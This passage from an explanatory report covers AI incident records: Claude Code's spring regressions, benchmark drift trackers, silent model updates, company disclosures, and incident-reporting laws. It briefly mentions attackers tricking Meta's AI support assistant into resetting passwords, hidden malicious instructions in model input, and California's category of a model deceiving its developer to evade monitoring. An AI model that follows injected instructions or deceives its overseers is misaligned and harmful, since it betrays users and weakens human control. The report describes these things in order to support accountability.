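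Anthropic did not confirm that hiding the text had done any harm, or that it rationed reasoning at busy times. It also did not explain the February decline. Claude was already down to 2.8 files per edit in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change on Anthropic's list. The new way of allocating reasoning, which Anthropic introduced on 9 February, fits the timing better. Cherny had said the company was investigating this change, but the postmortem doesn't mention it. The third change on the list came two weeks after Laurenzo's post, so it cannot have caused anything in the logs.

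### Why Anthropic's own tests missed the faults

The first change was more a misjudgement than a failure of testing. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had made Claude slightly less capable but much faster. The company decided the trade was worth it, but many users disagreed.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

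With the third change, Anthropic told Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and, in most cases, no more than 100 in a final answer. Anthropic found no problem in several weeks of testing. It later removed the system prompt's lines one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.7.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. The faults affected different customers at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Neither staff use nor the company's tests initially reproduced the faults.

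Anthropic's postmortem credits people who used Claude Code's feedback command "or who posted specific, reproducible examples online" with making the fixes possible. It doesn't name Laurenzo. Reports sent through the feedback command are private, so outsiders can't compare them with the public posts. The timing is some evidence that the public posts influenced the default setting, since Anthropic restored the high default for most models on 7 April, five days after Laurenzo's post and one day after Cherny had defended medium. The evidence that they led to the bug fix is weaker. If the search for the bug's cause took over a week and ended by 10 April, it probably began around the time of Laurenzo's post or earlier.

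Anthropic's response still came slowly. LeadDev quotes a technology executive who pointed out that about seven weeks passed between the first change and the postmortem. In the meantime, Anthropic declined to answer specific questions on the record from Fortune (2026). InfoQ (2026) reports a complaint that the company had changed the system prompt without telling users, even though its published benchmark results came from an older one. It also describes a Reddit complaint that Claude Code was handing tasks to a cheaper model, which the postmortem did not address.

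In July, AMD nevertheless announced that it would embed Claude across its software development and engineering teams (Fortune, 2026).

### What else had changed in the logs

Before Anthropic's postmortem, the logs were weaker evidence than their size suggested, because Vanik's work had changed at the same time as the product. In February Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of the software. By early March there were five to ten or more at a time, across ten projects. A new project may need more writing and less reading than an old one, which would lower the number of files read per edit even if Claude behaved as before. A growing codebase could also make the tasks harder.

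The baseline was also small. Claude made 72 edits to unread files in the first period, 6.2% of all edits, which implies a total of about 1,160. The same calculation gives nearly 15,000 for 8–23 March. Vanik had lost most of the January logs, reportedly because Claude deleted them.

The main measure was unstable even within the baseline. Claude read 21.8 files per edit over the first three days and 6.3 the following week. That 71% fall is as large as the one from 6.6 to 2.0 that alarmed Laurenzo, but it happened during the analysis's "good" period. Opus 4.6 also came out partway through the baseline, so some of the early sessions probably ran on an older model.

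The analysis reports an 80-fold rise in requests to Anthropic's servers, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, and attributes part of it to Claude wasting effort on failed attempts. But it also counts 5,608 user prompts in February, and each prompt normally needs at least one request. Most of February's requests are therefore almost certainly missing from the count, which makes the rise look larger than it was. The analysis warns that its January count is incomplete but gives no such warning for February.

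Hiding the reasoning text created a different problem, because nobody outside Anthropic could then check whether the signatures still tracked its length. If Anthropic had changed how it generated the signatures, the estimates would have become misleading without outsiders noticing.

A monitor written by another user, the developer behind timetobuildbob, had similar weaknesses. It grades an agent's sessions and raises an alarm when the average falls. A later run on data from 16–20 April showed that it would have detected a drop in Claude Code's average grade within two or three days of the third change. The run also showed a larger drop for Grok 4.20, an xAI model running in a different program. Anthropic's instruction could not have affected Grok, so the tasks or the grading may have changed too.

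### MarginLab's daily tracker

A benchmark tracker gives the agent comparable tasks every day, so changes in the work don't distort the results. MarginLab set one up after Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem on three infrastructure bugs. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab's statement that it has no affiliation with the leading AI developers. Dylan Brown kept a similar log for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and described it in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*.

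MarginLab runs 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems, on the latest public version of Claude Code. It adds no software of its own. All three spring faults were in Anthropic's software around the model, so a tracker that called the model through the API instead would have missed them.

The main difficulty is noise. If Claude Code solves a share *p* of the tasks and the *n* runs are independent, the standard error of the measured pass rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For one day's 50 runs at a pass rate of 58%, that is about 7 percentage points. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the smallest change that MarginLab counts as statistically significant.

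| Runs | Standard error at a 58% pass rate | Change MarginLab requires |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (one day) | 7.0 points | 13.8 points |
| 350 (one week) | 2.6 points | 4.8 points |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | 1.3 points | 2.3 points |

The required change is roughly twice the standard error in each case, so chance alone would push the score past the daily threshold, up or down, on about one day in 20. A real fall of 3 points would have to last about three weeks before it was likely to be detected.

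These figures assume that the tracker's runs are independent, which is not fully true. All of a day's runs use the same version of Claude Code and probably meet similar conditions on Anthropic's servers, so they can succeed or fail together. This makes daily results vary more than the formula predicts.

Reusing the same tasks has the opposite effect. Suppose Claude Code always solves 26 of the 50 tasks, never solves 18 and has an even chance of solving each of the other six. The average pass rate is 58%, but only six tasks can change the result, so the standard error of a day's pass rate is about 2.4 points instead of 7. But a month of runs on the same 50 tasks gives a precise result only for those tasks, which may be a poor guide to Claude Code's performance on other work.

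In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) adapt McNemar's test, a statistical method from 1947, to compare results on the same tasks before and after a change. The test compares results task by task and ignores tasks with the same result both times. Suppose an agent solves 580 of 1,000 tasks before an update and 555 afterwards. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 percentage points, so a fall of 2.5 points could easily be chance. But suppose 65 tasks went from success to failure and 40 went the other way. If the update had made no difference, those 105 changes should split about evenly, and a split at least this lopsided towards failure would occur only about 1% of the time.

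Kübler and colleagues used this approach to detect drops in accuracy as small as 0.3%. They also recommend leaving out tasks whose results are unlikely to change, because running them costs money and doesn't help detect a regression. SWE-Bench Pro may contain many such tasks. OpenAI audited it and flagged 27.4% of its tasks as broken, although MarginLab uses a selected subset that may exclude them.

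Money is the other constraint. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, someone who appeared to be the tracker's maker called the daily results "not super useful" and said running 50 tasks a day would cost $100 to $150 daily at API prices. MarginLab was using a $200-a-month subscription instead. One of the creators of SWE-bench, the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro is named after, advised running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. That would produce at least as many runs in a day as MarginLab gets in four weeks, but would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day at API prices.

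### An alert in January and silence in April

MarginLab's tracker signalled a decline in January 2026. In the Hacker News thread about the decline, Anthropic employee Thariq thanked users for the report and said that a fault had entered Claude Code on 26 January and that Anthropic had rolled it back on 28 January, "as soon as we found it". It isn't clear whether the alert helped Anthropic find the fault. The tracker makes only about 100 runs in two days, which gives a standard error of about 5 points, so the fault must have been fairly severe if it caused the alert by itself. The fault could not explain any decline before 26 January.

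The tracker seems to have missed the faults that were active in early April. StanAngeloff shared Laurenzo's post on Hacker News as *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, and on 6 April a commenter there noted that the tracker's status was "Nominal". One comment is weak evidence, and it doesn't cover later readings. But there are good reasons to expect a tracker of this kind to miss each of the three faults.

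The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, whereas a benchmark run normally continues without a break. The instruction to write shorter messages was in effect for four days, or about 200 runs. The standard error for 200 runs is about 3.5 points, which is more than the 3% drop Anthropic eventually found.

The lower effort setting lasted long enough for the tracker to detect a change, with more than 1,600 runs by 6 April. If the tracker used the default setting, its normal results suggest that medium effort made little difference on its tasks. That would agree with Anthropic's tests and would not contradict Laurenzo. Vanik's agents worked for half an hour or more at a time and had to follow more than 5,000 words of project rules. Slightly less careful work could do much more damage there than in a short, self-contained exercise.

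### Whether outsiders can tell that a model has changed

Developers could make detection easier by announcing their changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) examines how far they do so. It defines a silent update as a change in a system's behaviour that its provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date. It scores nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access.

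All nine providers gave their models version numbers or dates. But customers often use a general name that points to the current version, and only two providers published a list showing which version that was. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while moving it through ten documented releases. Eight providers kept a public log of changes, but by the study's scores only three used it to record changes in the behaviour of existing versions.

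None of the nine let an outsider confirm that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety evaluation. Anthropic came closest by naming the exact version it had tested, but customers still had to trust that they were getting that version.

OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points out of 37, followed by Cohere with 22 and Anthropic with 20. Meta scored lowest, with 8. One person did all the scoring, and a second researcher checked the evidence but did not rescore the providers, so small differences in rank mean little. The study measures what companies disclose and does not test whether outsiders could detect undisclosed changes, as trackers try to do.

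Contracts can discourage that kind of testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers either restrict benchmarking or have broader clauses about competing products that might cover it. Anthropic is in the second group. In July 2025 it cut off OpenAI's API access under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among its concerns.

Better verification is technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, so a customer can check that the model is identical to one tested earlier. Such a code would not have exposed the spring faults, because the models themselves had not changed.

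Abraham and Bucknall also propose that providers log every change to the surrounding parts of a system, including system prompts and limits on reasoning, within a fixed period. Such a log would have helped users connect the decline with the lower effort setting and, later, with the instruction to write shorter messages. It would have helped less with the bug, because Anthropic could have logged only what it meant to change.

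## What companies do after an incident is recorded

Anthropic eventually reversed the changes that Claude Code's users had complained about, but one well-documented case is a poor guide to how companies usually behave. Several studies that looked for responses to hundreds or thousands of recorded incidents found that companies often make some public statement but seldom explain what went wrong.

### How often companies answer

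In December 2022 the AIID added a form for companies to submit their own accounts of incidents. Schwartz (2022), in *Introducing AI Incident Responses*, compared this to self-reporting in computer security and promised that the website would praise companies that took part.

By March 2025 no company appeared to have done so. *From Incidents to Insights* found that 48 (5%) of the 962 incidents then in the database had at least one report that editors had tagged as a response. The database defined a response at the time as an official statement by the organisation allegedly responsible, and 97% of the 163 tagged reports didn't meet that definition. Many described what victims, parents or lawmakers had done. Others quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist, often to blame someone else. When Sports Illustrated was accused of running AI-written articles under invented names, its publisher said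 an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them.

Only five reports were official responses. For example, Microsoft published a blog post about its racist chatbot Tay, and the operator of a security robot that ran into a toddler in a shopping centre released an incident report. The companies said they would learn from the incidents but didn't say what they had learned or would do differently.

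About 4% of incidents drew a response when the same organisation had both built and deployed the system, even though it was obvious whom to ask. The rate was about 15% when neither the developer nor the deployer was known. The first group made up almost 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with responses, while the second made up 9.4% of all incidents and 29% of those with responses.

Four fifths of the incidents with no known developer or deployer involved deepfakes. After fake nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school circulated among students, the AIID's editors tagged 21 responses to the incident, ranging from a parent's letter to a bill in Congress. People seem to have acted partly because the victims had so little legal recourse.

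This shows that identifying the company responsible is not enough to get a response. It doesn't show that companies are more accountable when nobody can identify them, because the responses in those cases came from other people. The gap between 45% and 33% could also be chance. If responses were unrelated to who built the system, a sample of 48 would still show a share of 33% or lower about 7% of the time.

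The study also suggests, more tentatively, that companies give organisations fuller answers than they give individuals. Microsoft responded with a blog post after Tay harmed users, but after a later incident in which it harmed an organisation, it opened an official investigation within a month. These are only two incidents, and they differed in more than the kind of victim. Users did better when an authority intervened. Seven of the incidents with responses harmed users of a system that one organisation had both built and deployed. Three of these led to action under existing laws, such as those on trading and data, while the responses to the other four were mostly insubstantial.

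*What Comes After Harm?* (2025) used a looser definition of a response, counting any denial, justification or apology by those allegedly responsible, and found one in 541 of 1,060 incidents (51%). AI companies had issued statements in 489 of them. In many cases the statement was the only public response. Much of the difference from the AIID's 5% is probably because the studies counted different things and the AIID's editors began tagging responses only in 2023.

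### Which responses the press reports

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues sorted reported responses into 32 types. They used one news article for each of 9,705 entries from the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor. A language model listed the actions reported in each article, then labelled them. It found no response to an AI incident in 2,803 articles, and the researchers ended up with 6,893 classified entries.

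| Reported response | Share of classified entries, by database |
|---|---|
| Action by a court, the police or a regulator | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Reporting of the incident | 29–42% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 20–25% |
| Compensation and other financial or market measures | 13–16% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

These percentages include responses from anyone, such as a lawsuit by bereaved parents, so they are not the rates at which companies respond. The researchers also used only the first article linked to each entry, so they missed responses that appeared only in later coverage.

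The labels don't distinguish between what a company announced and what it did. In January 2023 the technology site CNET told staff it would stop using AI to write articles, after many of the AI-written articles turned out to contain errors. In February it was reportedly preparing to start again.

Denial is probably more common than the table suggests, because a company that says nothing rarely makes the news. Internal repairs are probably underrepresented too, since companies seldom publish them. The labels are also approximate. The model was given the names of the 32 types but not their definitions, and it filed one entry under denial because an executive had told a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you." Two people who labelled 300 entries under the same conditions agreed on only about two thirds of the labels that either had used.

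### Incidents in companies' financial filings

Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, must disclose material risks in their filings, those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. They can be liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the harms in incident databases appear in these filings. Disclosure may reduce harm, since injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings.

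The researchers merged the same three databases into 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026. Only 2,230 involved an SEC-registered company as provider or deployer, and 1,901 of those had suitable filings from both before and after the incident.

A filing written before an incident cannot mention it, so the researchers compared types of risk. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 assigned each incident to one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities, and did the same for passages about AI in the filings' risk sections. The researchers then checked whether the company had disclosed the incident's risk type in the filing in force at the time, and whether it disclosed that type in its next filing or reported the incident separately.

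In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed that type of risk in its filings both before and after the incident. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet disclosed no matching risk in either filing.

| When the company disclosed the risk type | Incidents | Share |
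|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

The figures in the second row would be much higher if incidents generally led companies to disclose new risks. Companies that had already disclosed the risk rarely added anything about the incident. Only 23 incidents (about 1%) led to a revision that referred to the technology, product or harm involved. Companies themselves reported 33 incidents (1.7%). After a fatal crash, Tesla made such a revision in July 2022 that mentioned its Full Self-Driving feature by name. Meta's response to an incident was more typical. In April 2026, hackers began tricking its AI support assistant into resetting Instagram passwords. Meta had warned in January of attacks on AI agents, and its next filing changed the wording but added nothing specific about this kind of attack.

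Matching by risk type is generous to companies because it can count vague statements as disclosure. In a check of 94 incidents with a disclosed risk type, the matched passage described the harm in 89, but almost half of those passages were very general. Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosure of the risk that Bing's chatbot would make things up. When the researchers used seven risk types instead of 24, companies had still not disclosed the relevant risk in 42% of incidents. When they counted a mention of any AI harm as disclosure, the figure was 26%.

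The share of incidents involving a risk type the company had not disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had mostly started disclosing AI risks at around the same time, after ChatGPT's release, rather than in response to their own failures. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a risk type, only 6% came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company.

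The study's biggest gap is that it leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, TikTok, Anthropic and X. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. Failing to disclose a risk also doesn't necessarily break the law, because an incident such as one misleading image in Google's search results may be too minor to matter to Alphabet's investors.

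Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, reached a similar result by searching company filings for specific incidents. Using a method fixed in advance, they checked filings from the 12 months after each of 307 AIID incidents. Companies specifically disclosed four of the incidents (1.3%) and mentioned a directly related legal consequence of three more. These seven tended to involve large financial effects or formal legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its robotaxi company, Cruise. They found no sign that companies were more likely to disclose more severe incidents, but seven cases are too few to settle that. Because the two studies share many incidents, their agreement is more a check on the method than evidence from a new sample.

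### Harms to the company and harms to society

Companies disclose the risk of system failures far more often than the risk of harms to society. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk by the next filing for 67% of system failures, which include errors, unreliable performance and security attacks. They had done so for 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power.

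This is probably because the filings are for investors. A driver injured in a crash can sue Tesla, and Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk type before 93% of its incidents. Disinformation harms the public at large, so individuals can rarely sue over it. Even when companies disclose failures, they often describe themselves as the victims. In 245 of 383 disclosed incidents involving AI safety and system failures, companies named only themselves as harmed in the matching passages, for instance through lost revenue or reputational damage.

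If a company discloses many risks, some will match its later incidents by chance. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within the same year. By chance alone, companies would have previously disclosed the risk type for 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society. They had actually disclosed it for 62% and 1%. The gap between system failures and harms to society also appeared within individual companies. Alphabet, for example, had previously disclosed the risk type for 66% of its system failures and none of its harms to society.

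The size of the gap depends heavily on the categories. With seven broad risk types, the share of harms to society that companies never disclosed falls from 98% to 58%, while the share for system failures stays at 33%. Under the broader categories, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers also counts as a warning about damage to the news media, which is a good reason to prefer the narrower ones. Even so, the direction of the result is more reliable than the 2% figure.

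### A study with a comparison group

None of these studies can show that recording an incident changes what a company does, because they don't compare recorded incidents with similar unrecorded ones. A follow-up to the Gender Shades audit comes closer.

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They used the access any software developer could get and a set of parliamentarians' photographs that was more balanced by sex and skin type than most. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the results to the three companies that December and published the study, which named the companies, in February 2018.

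Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest group error rates, in percentage points.

| Company | Named in the first audit | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
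| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

Because the researchers used the same photographs both times, they could measure how much the named companies' software had improved. The unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, help to rule out a general improvement in such software as the explanation. Their gaps should also have been small by August 2018 if all such software had been improving, but they were about as large as those of the named companies before the audit. Incident databases normally provide neither failure rates from before and after an incident is recorded nor a group of companies that received no attention for comparison.

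IBM and Microsoft also referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. Together, these findings are good evidence that the audit influenced the companies, but they are weaker than an experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too, from a worse starting point. The researchers also didn't choose the companies at random. They picked Kairos partly because it had publicly engaged with the first audit, so the publicity had already reached it.

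The improvement was also narrower than the companies' announcements might suggest. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, but it counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. The follow-up audit, which counted every answer, measured 16.97%. A later US government study of 189 algorithms found large racial differences in another task, checking whether two photographs show the same person.

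The audit identified a specific fault and named several competitors at once, so each company had a reason not to be the last to improve. Arena likewise promised changes to its leaderboard after critics measured the effects of private testing. An incident report about one person's bad experience puts less pressure on a company because it can be treated as an exception.

### Whether fear of lawsuits explains the silence

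McGregor attributes companies' silence to liability law. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery, so a frank written account of a failure could help the victim's lawyers as much as it helps other engineers. McGregor says many companies instead keep "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as a harm.

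A company can warn investors in general terms that its AI might fail without admitting anything to a victim, whereas describing an actual failure might help the victim's case. Companies gave general warnings for about half of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched, and reported the incident itself in fewer than 2%. The specific disclosures that Chincholikar and Chawla found mostly came after the financial or legal consequences had become hard to hide.

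Companies are also more open when the evidence helps them. *What Comes After Harm?* reports that Tesla, facing a lawsuit over a crash, released the vehicle's logs to suggest that the driver was at fault. Some of the fullest explanations, such as Anthropic's account of the faults that made Claude Code worse at programming, concern problems that had not injured anyone.

Companies may rarely disclose harms to society because these harms cost them little and investors don't ask about them. Fear of lawsuits doesn't explain the lack of disclosure, since few people could sue over such harms. Low costs and a lack of questions from investors could also explain why a company as large as Alphabet leaves out most individual incidents, whether or not it fears a lawsuit.

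The finding about organisations and individuals also fits poorly with McGregor's account, although the evidence for the finding is thin. An organisation can usually afford better lawyers than an individual user, so a company worried mainly about lawsuits should be more guarded with organisations. In the two cases above, Microsoft was less guarded with the organisation than with the individual. It may have cared more about its relationship with the organisation than about the legal risk.

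Lawsuits can also force companies to act. In November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million settlement over privacy at Facebook, Meta switched off the site's face recognition. Allmendinger and colleagues cite this and Cruise's recall of the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023 as examples of change that followed outside pressure rather than disclosure. None of these studies compares how companies respond to similar incidents in countries where victims can easily demand internal documents and in countries where they can't, which would be a better test of McGregor's explanation.

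## Incident-reporting laws and the public's part in them

Companies seldom explain an AI failure unless they have to, and a few governments have begun to require it. The European Union and California already require companies to report some failures, and New York and Illinois will follow at the start of 2027. These laws can give officials information that volunteers cannot get, but they cover far fewer failures than the public records do, and most of the information reported stays confidential.

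### From a volunteer database to an official form

Volunteer records have had their best-documented influence on governments through a reporting form that the OECD drew up for countries to adopt. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible questions from the AIID and three OECD sources: its scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal of product recalls and its incidents monitor. They kept ten questions that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 to fill gaps.

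Only seven of the 29 questions are mandatory. They cover the report's title, a description, the AI's role, the severity, the type of harm, supporting material and some information about the person reporting. People can identify themselves as a user of the system or as someone it affected. They don't have to name the system or the company behind it. This suits users who don't know which model they were talking to, but a report that names no company is of little use for accountability.

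The OECD also planned to let people submit incidents to its monitor, and Perset and colleagues wrote that it could learn from how the AIID vets submissions. They thanked Sean McGregor, the AIID's founder, among other experts. McGregor says that the OECD's form in turn prompted work on incident standards at ETSI, a European standards body, and ISO, its international counterpart. He has a stake in this account, although the OECD paper supports the first part of it.

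The same influence is harder to find in the laws. The OECD's definition of an incident lists almost the same harms as the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", but the European Commission had proposed a similar list in 2021, before the OECD's expert group existed. California's law credits a report the governor commissioned and mentions no incident database.

### The NIST workshop

On 14 May 2026 the US standards agency NIST held a workshop on AI incidents. In its AI Action Plan, the White House had told the agency to help build AI into existing plans for responding to emergencies and cyberattacks. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented NIST's proposal for two categories of incident. The first covers attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or hiding malicious instructions in its input, and the second covers harm from misuse or malfunction.

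Their examples of malfunction include "encouraging user delusions or self-harm", which is the kind of harm the Human Line Project records. But NIST plans to focus its misuse and malfunction work on national security and public safety. A delusion that leads one person to lose a job could easily fall outside that focus.

McGregor spoke for the AIID. Most of the other speakers came from technology companies, security firms, research organisations and government. NIST had invited developers, incident responders, academics and officials, but did not list users. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading AI developers, also left users out of its account of reporting. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes incident reporting as a one-way process, typically from industry to an authority.

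### What the laws require

| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread harms | National authorities or the AI Office |
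| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | 72 hours | The state |

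None of these laws requires anyone to publish the individual reports. Mengesha and colleagues add that the EU's two sets of reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine them.

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. High-risk systems are mostly those used for purposes the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit.

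Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the timing of Article 73 is more complicated. A law amending the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendment postpones the main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, the European Parliament gives 2 August 2028.

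Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so its starting date of 2 August 2026 appears unchanged. But the postponed rules include the one that determines which systems are high-risk. Until that rule applies, the duty to report probably has little practical effect.

The amendment also changes who receives some reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office will supervise AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models and receive serious incident reports. This may help bring together some information otherwise scattered among national authorities.

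California's definition is much narrower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers who have used, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They must report four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
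4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

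The fourth kind of event is unusual because it requires no harm. It could cover a failure inside a company's offices that no customer would see.

A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to report. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. New York's law has the same revenue threshold and the same maximum penalty for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

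Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the other two state laws but adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require such audits. If an audit covers a company's internal records of incidents, the auditor might find one that the company failed to report.

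### The public's channel in California

SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state. The page for Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center links to a portal where developers and the public can submit reports confidentially.

A report under the law includes the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. A user can easily give the date and description, but the other two are much harder because someone outside the company rarely knows whether a model deceived its developer or was being used internally.

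The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but the law says only that it "may review reports submitted by members of the public". It doesn't have to reply to the sender or ask the company for an explanation. The reports are also exempt from the state's public-records law. The California Legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold instructions for an attack, but a weaker one to withhold the name of a company that has fixed a fault.

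There are no official figures yet on how many people have used the portal. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual report as due on 1 January 2027. The annual report will contain only anonymised, combined information about incidents the office has reviewed, so it may leave out reports from the public that nobody reviewed.

When developers release a new model, SB 53 also requires them to publish a way for people to contact them. A user can therefore complain to the company as well as the state, but has no right to an answer from either. According to Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, China has required providers of generative AI to set up channels for users' complaints since 2023. In this respect it goes a little further than SB 53. Companies there must also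 report illegal content to the government, but this serves a very different purpose from tracking harm to users.

### One recorded incident under each law

Incident databases recorded Google's Gemini telling a student to die, but probably none of these laws would require a report if it happened again.

Article 73 would not normally apply, because a general chatbot isn't a high-risk system. Article 55 would cover Google's model, but an abusive message that leads to no serious harm is not a serious incident. The message would not fit any of California's four kinds of critical safety incident. New York's law is also limited to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and Illinois's similar law would probably not cover the message either.

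Suppose instead that a user in Europe had died by suicide after such a message. Article 73 would still not apply, but Google would probably have to report the death under Article 55, because the Act includes harm that a model causes indirectly. Google might, however, dispute that the message contributed to the death, as companies have done in lawsuits over suicides.

California would probably not require a report even then. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", but the phrase doesn't fit a chatbot that gives one terrible answer very well. A hundred separate deaths might not count either, since the threshold applies to a single incident and harmful advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct the law lists.

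Official reporting duties could cover more than public records do when the people affected can't see a failure, such as a screening program's unfair rejection of job applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider that discovers illegal discrimination in such a program would have to report it under Article 73. But a provider that doesn't look for discrimination may have nothing to report.

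### A voluntary scheme in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal duty. On 18 June 2026 Deborah Ross, a Democrat from North Carolina, introduced H.R. 9333, the U.S. Congress' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), with one Republican and one Democratic co-sponsor. The bill was referred to the House science committee, and Ross then offered a replacement text, dated 20 June. As a bill, it creates no duties or rights. A week after the first bill, a member of the House introduced another, the U.S. Congress' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

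The replacement text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), would have NIST support a voluntary national database of flaws. NIST, a university or a research institution could run it. A flaw is a condition or behaviour that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on matters such as safety or security, even if no one has been harmed. Gemini's message could therefore qualify as a flaw, although nobody would have to report it.

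The bill's provisions on incidents are more cautious. NIST would bring people together to define incidents and judge whether voluntary tracking would be useful and worth the cost. It would report to Congress within three years and recommend ways for companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies to share information. That list omits individual users, so people like those who posted the ChatGPT screenshots in April 2025 might still need an organisation to report for them.

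### Who should report, and what

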